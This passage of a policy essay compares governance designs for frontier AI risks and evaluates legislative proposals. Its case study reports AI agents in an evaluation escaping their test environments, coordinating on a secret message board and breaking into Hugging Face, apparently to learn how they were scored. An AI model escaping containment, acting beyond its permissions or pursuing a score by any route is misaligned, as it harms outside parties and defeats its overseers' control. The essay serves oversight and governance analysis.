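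A foreseeability test focuses on what the company knew rather than who gave the order. Staff warnings are therefore valuable evidence, because a company that received them will struggle to claim it could not have foreseen the event. This may lead managers to discourage written warnings. California's whistleblower protections help counter this by making it illegal for companies to punish covered employees for reporting.

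A separate class action, which Duball describes, relies on California's computer fraud law. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot use its agents' autonomy as a defence. If it could, a developer's liability would shrink as its control over its models weakened, and nobody would be liable for the damage after a complete loss of control.

New York's law leaves some room for such a defence, because it preserves a large developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. "Factor" is a broad word, and a developer might argue that it includes the model's own behaviour. The provision may, however, only protect companies from paying for what a criminal did with their model, which would be fair in some cases of misuse.

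Neither suit is likely to settle who inside OpenAI should have acted. A court can find that the company's safeguards were inadequate without deciding which executive should have strengthened them.

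## Which designs fit which frontier AI risks

A lawsuit can settle who pays for one break-in, but only after the damage. The older designs mostly try to settle ownership beforehand, and each is strong in some of the four parts and weak in others:

| Design | Duty to watch | Duty to act | Means to act | Answering for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named duty holders | Strong | Strong | Strong, since they control the hazard | Uneven, since it depends on prosecutors |
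| Named managers | Strong, since ignorance is no excuse | Strong where the bank has broken a rule | Depends on the manager's real power | Mostly private, through supervisors and bonuses |
| A responsible committee | Strong, but it needs other bodies' data | Moderate, since a recommendation can be enough | Strong over banks, weak elsewhere | Public explanations, no penalty |
| Lead departments and registers | Strong for listed risks | Rests on policy that ministers can change | Strong for narrow risks, weak for pandemics | Weak |
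| Duties to assess | Strong, but only at intervals | Weak, unless the law sets a goal | Weak | Public criticism in Britain, little in the US |
| Liability for inaction | Weak | Clear only after a ruling or under a hammer clause | None | Strong, but often decades late |

Lawmakers in most of these fields managed to make some body watch for danger, but they had more trouble giving it power over the dangers it found. In 2018 the Financial Policy Committee knew that pension funds were borrowing, but other bodies regulated the funds. At Minamata the health ministry suspected the factory, but the trade ministry wanted the health ministry to keep quiet.

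Safety and banking law usually make whoever already controls a hazard responsible for it, so the owner is able to act. A committee, lead department or minister often has to persuade someone else to act. The designs also take effect at different times. An offshore platform can't start work until an official has accepted its safety case, whereas Minamata victims waited decades for a judgment.

To match a design to an AI risk, it helps to know who will see the danger first, who can stop it, whether a known standard of care exists, and whether the owner could pay for the loss. The ability to pay matters because a company that would go bankrupt anyway has little to fear from a larger damages claim. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would treat a developer as "large" if it had spent $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over three years. Like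 California's law, the bill counts damage above $1 billion as catastrophic, so a developer near the $50 million threshold could cause a loss twenty times its three-year revenue.

### Misuse

If somebody uses a model on a company's servers to plan an attack, the company's records will probably show the first signs, and the company can close the account. Later, a laboratory that makes DNA to order can refuse a dangerous sequence, and a software firm can fix the flaw an attacker hoped to use. But a developer that has published a model's weights can no longer monitor how people use the model or withdraw it.

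The standard of care is partly settled. Developers test models for weapons knowledge and train them to refuse dangerous requests, but nobody can say how much testing and training is enough. A rich developer could pay for the damage from a fraud or a hospital's lost records, but no developer could pay for a pandemic.

A duty on the developer fits this risk best, modelled on section 3 of Britain's 1974 safety act, which protects people outside the business. Although the criminal did the harm, the developer made the tool and is often the only party that can withdraw it. The "reasonably practicable" limit would excuse a developer that had taken every sensible precaution. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so for them the duty has to apply before release, which calls for a safety case.

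Lead departments can plan for the consequences, because a poisoning is much the same emergency whatever software the poisoner used. An assessment every ten years would add the least, because governments already know about this risk and the tools change within months.

### Loss of control in a company's own tests

The company running a test is usually the first to see agents escape, and for a while it may be the only party able to stop them. If it misses the signs, a victim will probably notice next. A government department would hear later and have no access to the company's computers. The damage could far exceed what the company could pay, so the law has to apply before the test starts.

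A safety case, with a named executive responsible for it, fits tests of AI agents best. The company would have to show how it would contain the agents, who would watch them and who could end the test. Few companies train the most capable models, so the regulator's workload would be closer to the offshore regulator's than to that of Britain's building regulator, which struggled to judge thousands of projects.

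It is hard to set a standard for containment. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported in September that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. If a regulator required that guarantee, an honest company could not give it, and the regulator would have to stop the tests, including those that check whether a model is dangerous.

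Offshore regulators faced a milder version of this problem, since no operator could promise that a platform would never catch fire. After the Piper Alpha disaster, operators had to provide a refuge where the crew could survive until they could evacuate. A regulator could likewise require an AI developer to show that escaped agents would do little damage and that staff would detect an escape within minutes. If the developer couldn't, the regulator would have good grounds to refuse approval.

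Rules that take effect when a product goes on sale, such as the European AI Act's, fail here. A risk register alone would also do little, because the department assigned the risk could not switch anything off.

### Many firms' systems at once

Suppose ten hospital groups each buy 10 tonnes of a drug a month, and suppliers can deliver 120 tonnes a month. Each group uses an AI agent to place its orders. When news breaks of a possible shortage, every agent orders three months' supply. Suppliers receive orders for 300 tonnes, and the shortage becomes real. Each agent has served its hospital group well, and each developer can show that its model did nothing dangerous. Pension funds sold gilts in 2022 in much the same way.

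Nobody is well placed to see this coming. Each hospital knows only its own orders, and a supplier may be the first to notice, too late to prevent the rush. No single firm can stop it, and no standard of care specifies how much a hospital should consider the other nine. Assigning duty holders or named managers therefore fails, because all of them could prove that they took reasonable steps.

A committee modeled on Britain's Financial Policy Committee best fits the risks from AI agents, provided that it can collect data from every firm and set limits for all of them at once. Stock exchanges already halt trading after a steep fall, and the committee could require a similar pause in automated orders. The Financial Policy Committee lacked data on small pension funds, so a committee for AI agents would need the power to demand records from the start.

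Compensation would need a shared arrangement too. American law requires the owners of all nuclear reactors to contribute if an accident at any one of them causes more damage than that plant's insurance covers. AI developers could join a similar pool. The pool would also give each developer a reason to worry about its competitors' safety, which matters when they are racing to release models.

### Harm across borders

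An agent running in one country can disable a computer in another within seconds. The victim's government sees the harm, but the company that could stop the agent, and any official who could order the company to do so, may be on another continent. The standard of care may differ between the two countries, and a victim who sues abroad will wait years for compensation.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries' readiness for these risks. The report was written for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. Fewer than 30% of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Cross-border information exchange and exercises also had clear gaps. The assessment relied on public information, so it may have missed confidential arrangements, and it could not show whether the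 published ones work.

The report proposes assigning responsibilities according to how much control each party actually has over a model and its permissions, what information the party can access, and how well it can respond. British safety law applies the same principle to factories. But no court or inspector can settle a dispute between countries over who had control.

A duty to notify is more achievable. In 1986, months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed a convention that obliges a state to warn others promptly of a nuclear accident that could affect them. A similar rule for AI incidents would make somebody responsible for monitoring and reporting them, but not for acting on them. The European Union has some power to act because companies must follow its rules to sell there. That protects Europeans, but a small country has no such leverage if a company can do without its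 market.

The two together fit cross-border harm better than any purely national design. A lead department can prepare its own country's hospitals and networks but cannot instruct a foreign developer. Courts, similarly, can order their own country's regulator to decide but not another country's. A treaty looks distant for now. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that President Trump, at the United Nations in September, repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

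### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation left their supposedly isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face. The incident reportedly began on 9 July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Axios wrote that agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. In its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

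Under each design, different people would have had to know about the danger, act on it, report it and answer for it:

| Design | Know | Act | Report | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty holder with a safety case | OpenAI, before the test | OpenAI, by containing the agents or cancelling the test | OpenAI, to the regulator that accepted the case | OpenAI in court, where it would have to prove it could not reasonably have done more |
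| Named manager | The executive responsible for evaluations | The same executive | OpenAI, to its supervisor | The executive, if a regulator proved a lack of reasonable steps |
| Committee | Its members, if companies had to send them data on escapes | Its members, by pressing regulators to set containment rules | The committee, in its public record | Its members, before legislators |
| Lead department | The officials who keep the entry on loss of control | The department, by coordinating the response | The department, to ministers | Its minister |
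| Duty to assess | The officials writing the next assessment | Nobody, until a strategy or programme followed | A minister, to the legislature | The minister, mainly for the document |
| Liability for inaction | A regulator with power over testing, if one existed | That regulator, after a court order or by a fixed deadline | The regulator, to the court | The state, probably years later |

Only the duty holder and the named manager could have ended the test that evening. British safety law protects people's health and safety, but the known harm at Hugging Face was to computers, so an AI law based on it would also have to cover damage to other firms' systems.

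A safety case would have required OpenAI to explain why it thought the environments were isolated, and an official could have asked for proof. That might not have been enough. Inspectors found poor maintenance on North Sea platforms with accepted safety cases, and Axios reported that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. If staff warned about model security for months, as the New York Times reported, a named manager would have been responsible for receiving those warnings and could not later have claimed ignorance.

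None of the six designs provides for anyone to investigate why an incident happened. In Britain, public inquiries with legal powers did that after Piper Alpha and Grenfell. After the AI attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let in three researchers from safety organisations, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, for six days. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, covered the reports that OpenAI and the outsiders published on 26 August and noted that the company had still not disclosed everything.

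METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. This access affects who is held responsible. If the agents learned in training to pursue a score by any route, the executive in charge of the tests would be the wrong person to blame, or at least not the only one, but an investigator who could see only the test logs would probably blame the tests.

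### A brokers' regulator for AI

Several proposals would add missing parts of ownership. The White House has been reviewing a plan for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by brokers and polices them under Securities and Exchange Commission supervision. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar proposal on 14 July. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes how such a body would work. Companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of release in the United States.

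This would strengthen the duty to watch, and the later condition would add means to act, because a company that refused would lose its American market. It suits misuse, where release matters most, but would come too late if a model escaped during the company's earlier testing.

The obvious weakness of an industry-funded tester is that it depends on money from the companies it tests. The article compares it to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the firms whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in 2008. The article recommends that only money from outside the industry pay for writing the safety standards, while companies pay for shared testing tools. The tester would also hold unreleased models from every leading developer, which would make it a target for spies, so it would need its own safety case.

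### A review of what agencies leave undone

The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) already compares the costs and benefits of rules that agencies propose. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, points out that OIRA has nothing to review when an agency doesn't propose a rule, although inaction is the more likely cause of a catastrophe. Courts don't fill this gap, because they rarely tell an agency that it should have worked on something else.

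He proposes that OIRA lead a review of catastrophic risks across government, with an interagency group and at least one round of public comment. The review would look for worthwhile measures that nobody is taking and for gaps in agencies' powers. It would start with the backlog and then become routine. The "prompt letters" that OIRA sent under George W. Bush are a precedent, as some of them urged agencies to address risks they had neglected.

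Of the five proposals, this one targets unclaimed risks most directly. It adds a duty to watch for gaps, including those that involve no AI company. But an agency that receives a letter can still do nothing, and Livermore says OIRA is already overstretched and would need more money. The review would be stronger if an agency had to accept a risk or publish its reasons for refusing, as British financial regulators must when they decline a recommendation. A published refusal would also show Congress where a new power was needed.

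### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, written by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to review every serious-incident report that developers file. Developers would have 72 hours to report a loss of control, whether or not anybody was hurt, so the July break-in would very likely have been reportable. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on 23 July and pending in committee.

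Developers above a higher threshold would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. It would assess their precautions at least every six months, including those for models used only internally. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for ten years.

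The bill therefore adds a strong duty to watch and real means to act. Its duty to act is weaker, because the Secretary "may" issue an order and has no deadline for answering the verifier. Requiring the Secretary to decide within, say, ten days and give reasons would help, because American courts will compel a specific step such as a decision by a fixed date.

Its safety standard is also lower than Britain's. Verifiers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion and expected catastrophic losses of $10 billion would pass, even if its developer declined to install a safeguard that costs $100 million and would halve those losses. The test in *Edwards* would require the developer to install it, because spending $100 million to avoid $5 billion of harm is plainly proportionate.

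The verifiers would be accountable for little. The bill makes them immune from claims over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. They could lose their licence if a model they had verified proved unsafe, unless they had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That exception rewards them for reporting problems, though it may also lead them to produce long lists of warnings. An auditor would report, as under the Illinois law, on whether the company's senior staff have the authority to carry out its safety framework, but no executive would be personally accountable for the risk.

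### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar on 23 September, goes much further. Their one-page summary describes a cabinet-level agency that would monitor advanced systems at every stage. It would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Roll Call reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before release.

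This comes closest to a public owner with all four parts, since one department would have a duty to watch, a duty to act and the means. It would also cover testing, which the brokers' model does not. Congress and the President could question one secretary about a failure.

The bill also contains a hammer clause. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations would stop immediately and resume only when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Presidents could leave the White House pandemic office empty without any company losing money, but this pause would give the country's richest companies a reason to press the President to fill the department's posts.

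But a pause of a year or two would hurt companies and investors, and Congress might postpone it before the department had hired anyone. Associated Press reporter Joey Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Casar said some opponents object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Under the bill, the department would have to work with the State Department to pursue one.

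### A government chief risk officer

The cheapest proposal is a single official who checks how departments manage their worst risks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called for a government chief risk officer in its 2021 report *Future Proof*. Large companies have long had chief risk officers, and the European code of practice also provides for them.

The officer would mainly help make owners answerable, by asking each year who owns a risk and what that person has done. In Britain the first question could be who now keeps the AI risk register. The officer would have no means to reduce any risk and, like the Cabinet Office, could not make departments produce good plans. So the officer would need a legal right to publish findings, including a list of risks that no department accepts. Without that right, a prime minister could easily ignore the officer.

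### Overlap, capture and early mandates

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that overlap between public bodies, which reformers call waste, is often a safeguard. Engineers similarly give a car two braking circuits because one may fail. If one agency misses a dangerous model 10% of the time, two independent agencies both miss it only 1% of the time. On this view, naming a single owner removes that safeguard.

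The calculation depends on the agencies staying careful and independent. If each relaxes because the other is there and misses the model 40% of the time, both miss it 16% of the time, which is worse than one careful agency would do. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, has warned that adding guards can have this effect. Two agencies that rely on the same company's test results will also make the same mistakes.

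Landau's argument is stronger for monitoring risks than for acting on them. Several people can usefully test a smoke alarm, but if all of them may replace the battery and none of them must, it may never get replaced. A sensible design would have many watchers who must report to one owner, with a fallback if the owner does nothing. The FRONTIER Act only partly follows this design. State attorneys general could ask to receive reports and could sue developers. But the bill would stop the President and every other federal agency from restricting a model over imminent catastrophic risk by any other route, so no other federal official could step in if the Secretary of Commerce did nothing. It would also bar states from enforcing laws that impose new audit or incident-reporting duties on developers, which its supporters regard as an advantage. Representative Scott Peters, quoted by Rep. Obernolte's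 office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, welcomed uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

A single owner also gives lobbyists a single target. FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry members on its board, and the Council on Foreign Relations article reports concern that even the public members' interests can drift. The Commerce Department would police an industry whose growth it exists to promote, as Britain's Department of Energy did before Piper Alpha. These risks are a reason to choose the owner carefully but a weak reason to have none, since a company that wants to avoid oversight does best when no one is responsible. Journalists and legislators can also notice a company lobbying one named official more easily than one persuading five agencies to stay out.

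The opposite danger is that the owner becomes a scapegoat. A junior official with no budget can be convenient to dismiss after a disaster, and the others will feel safer once an owner has been named. An owner should therefore be able to state in writing that they lack the means to manage the risk, which would pass it to their superior until the superior provides the means or accepts the risk personally. Some managers would use this to get rid of awkward jobs, but there would still be a record of who held the risk on each date.

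The hardest objection to answer is that naming an owner too early can lock in the wrong mandate. Britain's health department was responsible for pandemics, but it wrote its plan for influenza and then faced a coronavirus. Forkast reported that in September the G20 governments endorsed principles against creating new regulators just for AI and in favour of using existing rules for each industry. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that governments should not treat every new technology as a new kind of policy problem. He is probably right about a faulty medical device or lending system.

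The superintelligence bill shows how quickly a definition can go out of date. The sponsors' summary covers systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, while the bill itself, as Stan describes it, covers those that outperform people at most tasks. Current models may already be close to the first definition. The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold of 10^26 operations could also go out of date, because the Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the law would not cover those models unless Congress changed it.

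Lawmakers can avoid much of this by defining the owner's job in terms of harm, as the 1974 safety act does. A body responsible for AI systems that act outside their operators' control would not need a new statute each time the technology changed. It would need the power to raise or lower its own thresholds, and a deadline for Congress to review its mandate.
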